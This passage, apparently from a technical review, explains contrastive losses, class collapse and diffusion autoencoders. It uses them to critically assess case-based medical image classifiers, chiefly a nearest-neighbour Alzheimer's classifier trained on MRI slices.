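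If the second patient's scan instead has a cosine of 0.75, it is almost as similar as the partner. At a temperature of 0.1, this change raises the loss from 0.008 to 0.47 and the pull from 0.08 to 3.8. At 0.5, the loss rises only from 0.48 to 0.77 and the pull from 0.76 to 1.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives hardest to tell from the positive. This can help the encoder distinguish two diseases that look alike. But in SimCLR the hardest negative may well be a scan of another patient with the same disease at the same stage, which is the case a radiologist would want to see.

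In a large batch, a high temperature leaves even a perfect match with a tiny share of the softmax total. With 16,382 negatives at a cosine of 0, that share is 0.02% at $\tau=1$ and 57% at $\tau=0.1$. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that without scaled vectors and a suitable temperature, networks solved the matching task more accurately but learned worse features.

These figures include the positive in the denominator, as SimCLR does. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a variant that leaves it out. With that variant, the losses in the first example would be −0.49 and −4.87, and the pull on the positive would stay at $1/\tau$ no matter how close the two copies already were.

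### Every image of a class as a match

Khosla and colleagues adapted the loss to labelled data. In their supervised contrastive loss, the positives for copy $i$ are all other copies in the batch with the same label, a set called $P(i)$:

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}.$$

Since the vectors have length 1, the product $z_i\cdot z_p$ is their cosine similarity. The loss computes a logarithm for each positive and then averages them. Averaging the shares before taking the logarithm reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, from 78.7% to 67.4%. Taking the logarithm first, a large network reached 81.4%, 0.8 points above the best published result for the same architecture with ordinary training. To classify images, Khosla and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the finished vectors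 rather than using a nearest-neighbour vote.

In the temperature example, suppose that the original scan and the second patient's scan both show Alzheimer's disease, while the third patient is healthy. The second patient's scan was a negative under SimCLR but is now a positive. At $\tau=0.5$ the loss is the average of 0.48 and 1.48, or 0.98. The pull towards each positive is now $1/|P(i)|$ minus its share, divided by $\tau$. Before the division, the pull towards the second patient's scan is $0.5-0.228=0.27$, so training moves the two scans closer together. For the altered copy it is $0.5-0.619=-0.12$. This is negative, so training pushes the original scan away from its own copy, because the copy is more similar to it than the average for the class. The pulls vanish only when all the positives have equal shares, which means that the network no longer rates any image of the class as a better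 match than another.

### When a class collapses to a point

In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) study class collapse, the end of this process, where all images of a class have the same latent vector. Graf and others had already proved that collapse gives the lowest possible supervised contrastive loss when the classes are spaced evenly around a sphere. If there are only two classes, Alzheimer's disease and healthy, their points lie directly opposite each other on the sphere.

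A nearest-neighbour vote works very well in such a space because every archive image near the Alzheimer's point is an Alzheimer's scan. But all the Alzheimer's scans are almost equally near, so tiny leftover differences between the vectors would determine which three "most similar" patients appear on the radiologist's screen. She would see three examples of the disease but have no reason to think they resemble her patient more than other examples do.

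Spreading the vectors out is not enough to solve this. Chen, Fu and colleagues prove that swapping two images of the same class in latent space leaves the supervised contrastive loss unchanged. An image of mild atrophy could therefore trade places with one of severe atrophy without changing the loss, as long as both have the same class label. The proof assumes an encoder powerful enough to put any image anywhere. Real encoders tend to give similar vectors to images that look alike, so some order can survive within a class even though that order doesn't lower the loss.

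To measure how much survives, Chen, Fu and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but labelled each picture only as an animal or a vehicle. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its vectors to recognise the original ten classes. The classifier was right 51.8% of the time when the encoder had been trained with the supervised contrastive loss, and 77.6% with the SimCLR loss. If an encoder had kept only the difference between animals and vehicles, the classifier would have been right about 20% of the time, so even with the supervised contrastive loss the collapse was far from complete. Both encoders were also trained with an ordinary classification loss on the two broad labels, so only the contrastive loss differed.

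The gap was much smaller on CIFAR100, where the encoder learned 20 broad classes and the linear classifier then had to recognise 100 narrower ones. The classifier scored 56.1% with the supervised contrastive loss and 60.5% with the SimCLR loss. Chen, Fu and colleagues explain that fewer broad classes make collapse easier. A diagnosis of "diseased" or "healthy" uses only two broad classes, and each hides many differences of stage and type.

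Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) show theoretically, in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, that contrastive training without labels can neglect features that are relevant to the class but hard to learn, and learn easy, irrelevant ones instead. In brain scans, for example, a network might learn the shape of the skull and neglect slight atrophy. Xue and colleagues trace both this fault and the loss of detail within classes to the tendency of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to find simple solutions.

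### Ways to keep the differences within a class

One remedy mixes the two losses, so that labels separate the classes and altered copies preserve individual differences:

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{labels}}+\alpha L_{\text{copies}}.$$

*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) derives the smallest $\alpha$ that prevents complete collapse. For ten large classes, it is about 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9. For two classes of 100 images each, it is only about 0.05 at a temperature of 0.5. Collapse therefore seems easy to prevent in two-class problems, contrary to the explanation that Chen, Fu and colleagues give for their experiments. But the formula only rules out all vectors of a class being identical at the lowest possible loss. A class can avoid this and still be too compact,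 or too disordered, for its nearest neighbours to be informative.

Lee and colleagues also measured how $\alpha$ affects an encoder trained on 100 ImageNet classes. On their measure of spread, the variance within classes and the variance between classes add up to at most 1. The variance within classes was 0.014 with labels alone, 0.133 with equal weights and 0.830 with copies alone. They then trained linear classifiers on the encoder's vectors for eleven other image datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with labels alone, 69.1% with equal weights and 63.1% with copies alone.

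The mixture was best, but only by about one point over labels alone. That gap is surprisingly small if training on labels alone had nearly erased the differences within classes. A likely reason is that Lee and colleagues measured variance after the projection head and accuracy before it, and the encoder's vectors may keep details that the projection removes. If so, searching with the encoder's vectors should find more informative neighbours, even though the loss is computed on the projected vectors.

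Chen, Fu and colleagues used a different second term, which pulls an image towards its own altered copy and pushes it away from other images of the same class. This raised accuracy on the ten CIFAR10 classes from 51.8% to 77.1%. Lee and colleagues object that this term alone can be lowest when images of one class are farther from each other than from images of another class, which would make a nearest-neighbour classifier assign the wrong class. The objection is weaker when the label term has enough weight to keep the classes apart. On CIFAR100, the mixture with this term scored 58.7%, compared with 55.7% for the mixture with the ordinary SimCLR term.

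Another remedy is reconstruction. An autoencoder has to rebuild each image from its vector, so it can't give a mild case and a severe case the same vector without rebuilding them less accurately. Chen, Fu and colleagues trained an autoencoder to rebuild the image and predict its class, and joined its vector to the one from the contrastive encoder. With both remedies, accuracy rose to 79.1% on CIFAR10 and 65.0% on CIFAR100. Adding an autoencoder that also predicted the class improved the accuracy of the supervised contrastive loss by 11.0 points on average, compared with 2.0 points for an ordinary autoencoder trained only to rebuild images. The Alzheimer's classifier of Ijishakin and colleagues also combines a contrastive loss with reconstruction.

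The benefit was much less clear on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images and the only medical dataset in these experiments. The full method found hidden subgroups slightly better than the supervised contrastive loss alone, scoring 93.8 against 92.5. But it scored lower on the subgroup where each classifier did worst, with 92.6 against 93.3.

None of these tests evaluated the nearest image. A linear classifier can use one direction in the embedding space and ignore the others, while a cosine search compares whole vectors. An encoder's vectors may therefore contain enough information to separate mild from severe disease, yet a search may still return a severe case as the nearest neighbour of a mild one.

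The most direct remedy is to tell the network which images within a class belong together. If experts have graded the scans, a developer can treat only scans of the same grade as matches. In *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)*, Codella, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder for dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin) with triplets that reflected both the diagnosis and how similar the lesions looked to non-experts. Classifying new lesions by nearest-neighbour search then gave better results than training with disease labels alone, and the neighbours looked more similar to non-experts. However, lesions that look alike to non-experts may not be medically similar, because a dermatologist may care about a small detail that non-experts overlook.

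### Combined losses for skin lesions

Retrieval does not strictly need a contrastive loss. Patrício and colleagues describe a system by Tschandl and others that searched for similar skin images by the cosine between features from a standard classification network. Barata and Santiago (2021), in *Improving the Explainability of Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using CBIR*, set out to improve such features. CBIR stands for content-based image retrieval, the search for images by what they show. They started from cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong classifications, and added a triplet loss, a contrastive loss and a distillation loss. (Distillation generally means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another.)

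According to Patrício and colleagues, the combination gave the latent space more structure and improved classification on a 2018 collection of dermoscopic images. More structure helps the diagnosis but does not by itself make the neighbours more informative. If each type of lesion shrank to a single point, the space would be highly structured, but every melanoma would be equally close to the patient's lesion. Judging the explanations would require checking whether the nearest melanoma resembles the patient's lesion more than a randomly chosen melanoma does.

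### Pulling image regions towards concepts

Another approach replaces the broad disease label with narrower ones. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts such as lung opacity or an enlarged heart, and its model learns several part prototypes for each concept.

The first stage trains a network to predict which concepts, such as an opacity, are present in an image. As a by-product, the network produces a map for each concept showing which parts of the image are evidence for it, so nobody has to outline the opacity by hand. The program uses this map as weights to average the latent vectors of the image's regions, which gives one vector for the opacity in this patient's X-ray.

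These vectors turned out to be too specific to the images they came from. A vector for a pacemaker in one X-ray failed to locate the pacemaker in others. The second stage therefore passes the vectors through a projection and trains it, together with the prototypes, with a contrastive loss. In the version with one prototype $p_k$ per concept, the loss for a vector $v$ of concept $k$ is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(\lambda\, p_k\cdot v)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(\lambda\, p_{k'}\cdot v)} .$$

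This is the SimCLR formula with prototypes in place of other images and $\lambda$ in place of $1/\tau$. It pulls the vector towards the prototype of its own concept and pushes it away from the other prototypes. ProtoPNet's clustering and separation terms do something similar for classes instead of concepts.

With a single prototype per concept, all opacities would move towards one point, which is class collapse on a smaller scale. The full model has 100 prototypes per concept. It computes a vector's similarity to a concept as a weighted sum of its similarities to that concept's prototypes, with the largest weights on the nearest ones. Different kinds of opacity can therefore gather around different prototypes. As in ProtoPNet, the program then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real training image. In the last stage, a separate layer learns to predict the disease from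 the similarity scores.

Huy and colleagues checked whether the model's point of highest similarity fell inside a box marking signs of tuberculosis in a chest X-ray. It did in 60.9% of cases, compared with 8.8% for ProtoPNet. A model that used the same kind of concept labels without prototypes reached 55.1%, so most of the advantage over ProtoPNet probably comes from the labels rather than the contrastive loss. The model still learned some shortcuts. After doctors reviewed its 1,400 chest X-ray prototypes and 14 were removed as irrelevant, the share of cases with the point inside the box rose to 79.5%, while the classification score fell from 94.4 to 94.0.

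### What a vote of five to two means

The Alzheimer's classifier compares a patient's scan with its neighbours, the seven archive images that the encoder places nearest to it. If five neighbours have the disease and two are healthy, the 5–2 vote shows that the neighbourhood is mixed and that 71% of its scans are Alzheimer's scans. This percentage is also the patient's probability of disease only if several further conditions hold.

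Seven neighbours are a small sample. Even if they were independent draws from a population of patients just like this one, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 36% to 92%. Neighbours from the same patient, or from repeated scans, carry even less information. The vote can take only eight values, so changing a single neighbour can move it from 57% to 71%.

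The proportion also depends on who is in the archive. Suppose half of the people in the archive have Alzheimer's disease but only 10% of the patients at a clinic do. If each group's scans look the same in both places, the odds of 5 to 2 must be divided by nine for the clinic's patients. This lowers the probability of disease from 71% to about 22%, so "healthy" becomes the more likely diagnosis.

A simple vote ignores how similar the neighbours are. A scan of a brain tumour that resembles nothing in the archive still has seven nearest neighbours, and five of them may come from patients with Alzheimer's disease, in which case the program would diagnose Alzheimer's. The program could show the cosine similarities next to the retrieved cases, or give no diagnosis when they are low.

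Class collapse makes the votes more one-sided. When each class occupies almost a single point, nearly all the cases around a misclassified scan belong to the wrong class, and the vote may be 7–0. A supervised contrastive loss can thus make the classifier look more certain without making it right more often. To find out how reliable the votes are, a developer has to run the classifier on patients who are not in the archive and count how often 5–2 and 7–0 votes are correct.

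## Diffusion autoencoders and the Alzheimer's classifier built on one

Training a classifier on diagnoses alone can shrink each class towards a single point in latent space. One remedy is to train the latent vectors to help rebuild the images as well. Ijishakin and colleagues tried this with a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes an image into a compact semantic code and rebuilds it by removing noise step by step. Their classifier uses only the code, but the code's contents depend on how the model rebuilds images.

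### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by cleaning up noisy pictures. During training, the program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with static, in which every pixel is a separate random draw $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises from 1 to its maximum $T$, often 1,000. After a few steps the image looks grainy, and after the last one it is almost pure static. At the step where $\alpha_t=0.64$, a pixel with brightness 0.8 and a noise draw of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34.

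The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and predicts the static. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted static $\hat\epsilon$ and the real one. The prediction also gives a guess at the clean image, because the program can subtract the static again:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

If the network predicts −0.4 for the example pixel instead of −0.5, its guess at the brightness is 0.725 instead of 0.8.

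To generate a new image, the program starts from pure static and works back to step 0 in many small steps, making the picture more definite as it goes. One large step would give a poor result, because many images could have produced the same static and the best single guess is a blurred average of them. In the original procedure, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), the program adds a little fresh noise at each step, so the same starting static can lead to different images.

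The deterministic variant, the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), adds no fresh noise. It mixes the current guess at the clean image with the predicted static, in the proportions that belong to the previous step:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon .$$

With $\alpha_{t-1}=0.81$, the example pixel moves from 0.34 to 0.9 × 0.725 − 0.436 × 0.4 ≈ 0.48. DDPM and DDIM have the same training loss, so a developer can use either procedure with the same trained network.

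Under DDIM, each starting static leads to exactly one image, so the program can also run the steps in reverse, from a real image to the static that would produce it. That static is a kind of code for the image, and decoding it gives an accurate copy. But comparing these codes would be a poor way to judge which patients are alike. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) blended the static of two portraits and decoded the result. The resulting faces shared the composition and background colours of the originals but resembled neither person.

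### A semantic code and a noise code

The diffusion autoencoder of Preechakul and colleagues adds a second network, the semantic encoder, which turns the clean image into a vector $z_{\text{sem}}$ of 512 numbers. The denoising network receives this vector along with the noisy image and uses it to rescale its own internal features. The training loss is the usual one for diffusion models, with the semantic code as an extra input:

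$$L_{\text{diff}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z_{\text{sem}})-\epsilon\big\|^2 .$$

$\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoising network, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images and random noise. Training, which needs no labels, adjusts the encoder and the denoising network together, so the encoder learns to supply what the noisy image no longer shows.

The second code comes from running DDIM in reverse, from the image to noise, with the semantic code as an input at every step. This noise code, $x_T$, has as many numbers as the image and mostly contains information that the semantic code left out. It is not used in training. With both codes, the decoder can rebuild the image almost exactly.

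Preechakul and colleagues used portraits to test what each code controls. When they kept the semantic code and replaced the noise code with new random static, the same person appeared with small changes to the hair, skin, eyes or mouth. Changing the semantic code produced a different person. Linear classifiers could also predict forty attributes, such as smiling, from the semantic code. Their area under the curve (AUC) was 0.925, compared with 0.891 for codes from StyleGAN, an earlier kind of image generator. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the attribute than to a random image without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

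It is less clear whether the long chain of steps improves the code. The survey *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which Chen and others took a diffusion model apart in stages. They concluded that its useful representations come mainly from learning to remove noise, and much less from the diffusion process. A simpler denoising autoencoder might therefore work about as well in a case-based classifier.

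### Why rebuilding preserves differences within a class

Like any autoencoder, a diffusion autoencoder rebuilds a mild case and a severe case less accurately if both have the same code. The denoising network can get the width of the ventricles from the noisy scan when the noise is light, but it needs the code when the noise is heavy, and a shared code would lead it to produce something between the two brains. The loss does not use the diagnosis, so a difference between two patients counts as much as the same difference between a patient and a healthy person.

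How much the code helps depends on the amount of noise. Rearranging the formula for $\hat x_0$ shows how an error in the guessed image translates into an error in the predicted static:

$$\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|^2=\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,\|\hat x_0-x_0\|^2 .$$

The multiplier is 9 when $\alpha_t=0.9$, 1 when $\alpha_t=0.5$ and about 0.01 when $\alpha_t=0.01$. The network depends on the code most under the heaviest noise, but its errors there add little to the loss. Errors count far more under the lightest noise, where the noisy scan already shows most of the clean scan. The code therefore lowers the loss most at intermediate noise levels. Lozupone, Bria and colleagues (2025) give these steps more weight when training their three-dimensional version for brain scans, described in *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders*, for this reason.

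Reconstruction works against class collapse, but a few hundred numbers cannot hold every difference between two brains. Training keeps the differences that help to remove noise, whether or not they matter medically. The outline of the brain and the exact height of the slice both help to rebuild a scan, so two patients could end up as neighbours because their brains have the same outline.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

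Researchers often score reconstructions with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. The scores below come from two diffusion autoencoders that work on pixels or voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and one that works on compressed scans. The last column is for a separate diffusion model with no semantic code.

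| Model | Both codes | Semantic code with random static | No semantic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preechakul and colleagues, portraits | 0.991 | 0.677 | 0.917 |
| Lozupone and colleagues, full brain scans | 0.892 | 0.283 | – |
| Lozupone and colleagues, compressed brain scans | 0.962 | 0.869 | 0.962 |

In the portrait model, the noise code has 49,152 numbers, 96 times as many as the semantic code. The model without a semantic code still reconstructed portraits well, and for compressed brain scans, adding the semantic code did not measurably improve the reconstruction. A decoder could therefore reproduce a shrunken brain perfectly while the semantic code held no trace of the shrinkage. If a classifier searched for neighbours by semantic code, the shrinkage would then have no effect on the vote, even though it was visible in the reconstruction. Preechakul and colleagues caution that good reconstruction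 need not indicate a good representation. They add that the noise code can allow even images unlike the training data to be reconstructed well, although the codes for those images no longer have a usable meaning.

Part of the high score (0.869) for the semantic code in compressed brain scans has little to do with the individual patient. A separately trained decoder turns the compressed data back into a scan and adds realistic anatomy of its own. Lozupone and colleagues also aligned every brain to one template, so scans of two different people would already be fairly similar by this measure.

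A more direct check is to keep the semantic code fixed, redraw the static several times and look for the sign of disease in every version. Lozupone and colleagues show this for one patient with Alzheimer's disease and one healthy person. The patient's ventricles stayed enlarged each time. Two people is a small sample, but the result makes it plausible that a semantic code can hold a coarse sign such as ventricle size. It is more doubtful that the code holds fine signs. In the portraits, redrawing the static changed details such as strands of hair, and early damage from diabetes can appear in a retinal photograph as dots only a few pixels wide.

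### How the Alzheimer's classifier was built

Ijishakin and colleagues gathered 6,137 MR scans, 1,105 from the Alzheimer's group and 5,032 from the healthy group, from what they say are ten public datasets, though they name only eight. Software aligned each brain to a standard template, evened out the brightness and removed the skull. They kept one horizontal slice through the middle of each 130 × 130 × 130 voxel volume and shrank it to 64 × 64 pixels. The classifier works with 4,096 values per scan, down from roughly 2.2 million. A middle slice shows the ventricles well but may miss much of the hippocampus, which lies lower in the brain and shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease.

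The model is a smaller version of the diffusion autoencoder for portraits, with 7.6 million trainable parameters. Its decoder has no role in the diagnosis or the explanation, which consists of real training slices. Ijishakin and colleagues preferred real slices because ProtoVAE, an earlier model, decodes its learned prototypes into blurred images.

They trained the model in two stages. It first learned to rebuild 5,533 slices without using their labels. They stopped this stage after 340 epochs (passes through the data), when the reconstructions looked good to them. The model then learned to separate the classes over 500 epochs, using all 901 of those slices that came from Alzheimer's patients and 2,000 from healthy people. They set aside the remaining 604 slices in the dataset for testing.

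Ijishakin and colleagues define the full training objective as a sum of three losses, for reconstruction, contrast and prediction:

$$L=L_{\text{diff}}+L_{\text{contrast}}+L_{\text{pred}} .$$

But the second stage of the experiment, as described, uses only the contrastive and prediction losses. If that description is accurate, no loss in the last 500 epochs trained the encoder to keep the differences between patients that it had learned in the first stage. Some of those differences may well have survived, since training does not erase everything it stops rewarding. In the published examples, the displayed neighbours resemble the test slices, but this is weak evidence that the differences survived, because aligned brain slices of 4,096 pixels all look rather alike.

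It is also not entirely clear which images vote. According to the description of the method, the program compares a slice with the others in its batch, the small group it processes together, but the explanations show the most similar slices from the training set. Voting within a batch makes sense during training. For a new patient, the seven slices that vote have to come from the training set too, because otherwise the three slices shown in the explanation would not be among them.

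### The contrastive and prediction losses

For each batch, the program draws $M$ slices from each class. With $Z^p$ for the vectors of the first class and $Z^n$ for those of the second, the printed contrastive loss for a batch is

$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(Z^{p},Z^{p})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(Z^{p}_j,Z^{n}_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

Ijishakin and colleagues say that the numerator brings images of the first class together, but the printed formula uses the cosine similarity of $Z^p$ with itself. That similarity is always 1, so at a temperature of 0.5 the numerator would be $e^2\approx7.39$ regardless of the network's weights. Training could then change only the denominator, which pushes the two classes apart. Presumably Ijishakin and colleagues meant to compare different images of the first class.

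Even read literally, this loss favours class collapse. It is lowest when every vector of the first class points opposite to its partner from the second. Because the partners change from batch to batch, every vector of one class would have to be opposite to every vector of the other, which is possible only if all the Alzheimer's vectors share one direction and all the healthy vectors share the opposite one. The intended version would also pull the first class together, so it has the same tendency.

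The prediction loss has a different problem, which is that its gradient is almost always zero, so the network learns nothing from it. The loss is the cross-entropy between the true label and the majority label of the seven nearest neighbours. Its gradient measures how it responds to a very small change in the network's parameters. Such a change moves the vectors slightly but almost never changes which label wins the vote, so the loss stays the same. A developer can avoid this by replacing the majority with a share of the vote weighted by similarity, which rises smoothly as a neighbour with the correct label moves closer.

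The training program may well compute something more sensible than the printed formulas. Checking this requires the released code, Contrast-DiffAE, because the paper alone does not establish which losses shaped the latent space. If the program followed the formulas literally, the second stage only pushed the two classes apart.

### What 88% accuracy means

The classifier correctly labeled 95% of the training slices and 88% of the 604 test slices. Of the test slices, 400 came from healthy people and 204 from Alzheimer's patients, so labeling every slice healthy would score 66%. The test accuracy has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points from chance alone, at the 95% confidence level.

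An accuracy of 88% means about 72 errors, but Ijishakin and colleagues do not report how many were missed patients and how many were false alarms. If all 72 were missed patients, the classifier found only 65% of the Alzheimer's cases; if all were false alarms, it found every case but wrongly labelled 18% of the healthy people. The actual split is probably somewhere in between, and a clinic would need to know it because the two kinds of error have very different consequences.

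A smaller concern is how the researchers chose the number of neighbours. They tried 5, 7, 15 and 31, with up to ten epochs of training each, and kept the setting that did best. They do not mention using a separate set of scans for this choice. If they compared the settings on the test slices, 88% is slightly too high.

They support the claim of comparable accuracy with figures from six other papers. These range from 81%, for a network called Xception, to 97%, for a convolutional network, with the others at 84%, 88%, 90% and 91%. Each group selected and prepared its scans differently, so a gap of several points in either direction could come from the data. To measure how the case-based design affects accuracy, one would have to train a black-box classifier on the same 2,901 slices and test it on the same 604.

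The experiment also does not show whether the diffusion autoencoder was worth including. A comparison with the same encoder trained without the reconstruction stage, or with a different kind of autoencoder, would show what it contributes. Ijishakin and colleagues leave the comparison with other generative models to future work. They call their model a preliminary demonstration and presented it at a conference workshop.

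### Age, scanners and repeat scans

The people in the collection were 18 to 96 years old, with an average age of 45. In the Alzheimer's scans that Lozupone and colleagues used, the average age was 76. If the 1,105 Alzheimer's patients in this collection had the same average age, the healthy group averaged about 38. Brains shrink with age even without disease, so a classifier could do well by detecting old age rather than Alzheimer's.

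Age alone could produce this accuracy even if the two groups' ages overlapped. If all 204 patients in the test set and 72 of the 400 healthy people were over 60, labelling everyone over 60 as an Alzheimer's patient would also score 88%. The ages of the test groups are not published, so readers can't tell from the paper how realistic this example is. Ijishakin and colleagues note that the two classes partly mix in a plot of the latent space, which they attribute to the resemblance between old healthy brains and diseased ones. A test set with the same spread of ages in both groups would show how accurate the classifier is when age can't help it.

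Scans of three Alzheimer's patients with shrunken brains would not reveal such a problem to a radiologist, who would also need to see scans of healthy people the patient's age to judge whether the shrinkage is unusual.

Differences between scanners could give the classifier a second shortcut. Some of the named datasets, such as CamCAN and the Dallas Lifespan Brain Study, recruited healthy adults, so any feature peculiar to their images predicts the label "healthy". Correcting the brightness and removing the skull reduce such differences but may not eliminate them.

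Repeat scans matter more for this classifier than for most. Several of the datasets followed people over years. In the data of Lozupone and colleagues, 748 people with Alzheimer's disease contributed 2,064 scans, an average of nearly three each. If one scan of a person is in the training set and another is in the test set, the nearest neighbour may be a scan of the same brain from a year earlier, labelled with the correct diagnosis. Ijishakin and colleagues report the number of images but not of people, and do not state whether they kept all of a person's scans in the same set. They may have used only one scan per person, which would remove the concern.

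No clinician took part in the experiment. The researchers themselves judged the explanations intuitive because the neighbours looked like the slices being classified. They concede that whole slices don't show which region mattered, and suggest adding heatmaps to the neighbours.

### Changing the semantic code on purpose

The decoder that stands idle in the Alzheimer's classifier can help to investigate what a latent space contains. Atad and colleagues trained diffusion autoencoders on unlabelled medical images, then fitted linear classifiers to the semantic codes of labelled ones. Such a classifier draws a flat boundary through latent space. For a code $w$, the signed distance to the boundary is

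$$d=\frac{n\cdot w+b}{\|n\|},$$

where the vector $n$ points from the healthy side to the diseased side and $b$ fixes the position of the boundary. To make a counterfactual image, the program reflects the code to the other side:

$$w'=w-2d\,\frac{n}{\|n\|} .$$

In two dimensions, let $n=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and $w=(3,4)$. The distance is 4, and the reflected code is (−1.8, −2.4), at a distance of −4. The decoder then combines the reflected code with the patient's own noise code to preserve the fine details of the original image.

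The largest test of this kind on the spine trained the autoencoder on 12,019 CT slices of vertebrae. A linear classifier on the codes detected fractures with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for DenseNet121, a standard network that learned directly from labelled images. In grading the severity of diabetic eye disease, the best classifier on the autoencoder's codes had an F1 score of 0.31 and DenseNet121 had 0.32. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

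Atad and colleagues also used the distance from the boundary to measure severity. They calibrated it with only unfractured and severely fractured vertebrae, with no examples of the intermediate grades. The resulting grades had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.65 for DenseNet121, which was trained on graded examples. The autoencoder was trained without labels, yet its codes still ordered fractures roughly by severity, which supports the argument that reconstruction preserves differences within a class.

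When the researchers pushed a vertebra's code far in the healthy direction, part of a lung appeared in the counterfactual image. Fractures are more common in the lower back, away from the lungs, so the "healthy" direction also partly represented "higher up the spine". A plot of the codes confirmed that the autoencoder had grouped the vertebrae by level, so nearest neighbours in that space would tend to come from the same level, fractured or not. In another example, the fracture appeared in the vertebra above, while the one under examination stayed the same.

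A clinician who reviewed some of the images found further faults. The model had altered one spinal disc to show the most severe of five grades of wear, but it looked more like the second grade. Photographs of diseased retinas became blurred as the model made them look healthy. In one brain scan, the model removed only part of the swelling around a tumour. In other scans it changed the size of the brain, perhaps because it associated swelling with slices at a certain height.

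The technique is less useful for separating the effects of age from those of Alzheimer's disease, because a counterfactual that makes a patient's brain "healthier" would fill out the folds and narrow the ventricles, and one that makes it "younger" would look much the same.

### Whole brains instead of slices

Ijishakin and colleagues expected a three-dimensional version to do better, since a single slice leaves out most of the scan. The obstacle is the amount of computation it needs. When Lozupone and colleagues trained a diffusion autoencoder directly on voxels, they had to reduce the resolution, and reconstructing one scan took about two minutes.

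Their solution first compresses each scan about 170-fold with an ordinary autoencoder and runs the diffusion on the compressed version, which cut the time to about six seconds. The semantic encoder still reads the original scan, processing 128 horizontal slices one at a time with a network pretrained on everyday photographs. It then combines the results into a single code of 768 numbers. Only the final step uses labels, to train a linear classifier to tell Alzheimer's disease from health using these codes.

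Lozupone and colleagues divided their data by person, so no one's scans were in both the training and the test set. The two diagnostic groups also had similar average ages, 76 and 75. Under these stricter conditions, the linear classifier classified 83.7% of the test scans correctly. Accuracy was 74.7% with the codes from the voxel-based model and 84.6% with an encoder of the same design trained on the diagnoses.

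The results of learning with and without diagnoses differ by one point overall, but by more within each class. The published precision and recall imply that the linear classifier recognised about 91% of the healthy scans but only 70% of the Alzheimer's scans, while the encoder that learned from diagnoses recognised about 87% and 81% respectively. They also imply that healthy scans made up 64% of the scans in one test and 60% in the other, so the two results may not come from the same set of scans.

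A linear model could also estimate a person's age from the semantic code with an average error of 4.2 years, compared with roughly six years for always guessing the average age. Matching the groups by age prevents a classifier from using age to predict the diagnosis, but it does not remove age from the code. A search for similar scans could still return scans of people of the patient's age instead of people at the same stage of the disease.

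Other work uses the code to show how a disease develops. *AD-DAE* (2025) describes a diffusion autoencoder that shifts a brain scan's code to produce an image of later Alzheimer's disease. It learns this without matched pairs of earlier and later scans. Lozupone and colleagues blended the codes of a person's first and last scans to estimate a scan taken in between.

These models use the diffusion autoencoder but not the vote among similar patients. Adding the vote to the three-dimensional version would be simple, since the vote needs only the autoencoder's codes and their labels. With age-matched groups and no person's scans in both the training and test sets, it would also test diagnosis by similar cases much more fairly than the test on 604 slices did.

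## Accuracy compared with black-box classifiers

The Alzheimer's classifier reached 88% accuracy, but the black-box scores it was compared with came from other groups that used different scans. Such comparisons are common in papers on case-based classifiers, and they can overstate or understate how accurate these classifiers are relative to black-box ones.

Gallée and colleagues report that Proto-Caps, their lung nodule classifier with attribute prototypes, rated malignancy with 93.0% accuracy. Three black-box networks had scored 77.0%, 90.0% and 92.3% in their own papers. The prototypes don't explain Proto-Caps's higher accuracy, because the network scored 93.7% when Gallée and colleagues trained it without them.

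Some of the scores measure different things. An older explainable network in the same list scored 84.2% at sorting nodules into benign and malignant. Proto-Caps's predictions only needed to be within one point of the experts' average on a scale from 1 to 5, so an answer of 3, "indeterminate", counts as correct for a nodule that the experts rated 2 or 4.

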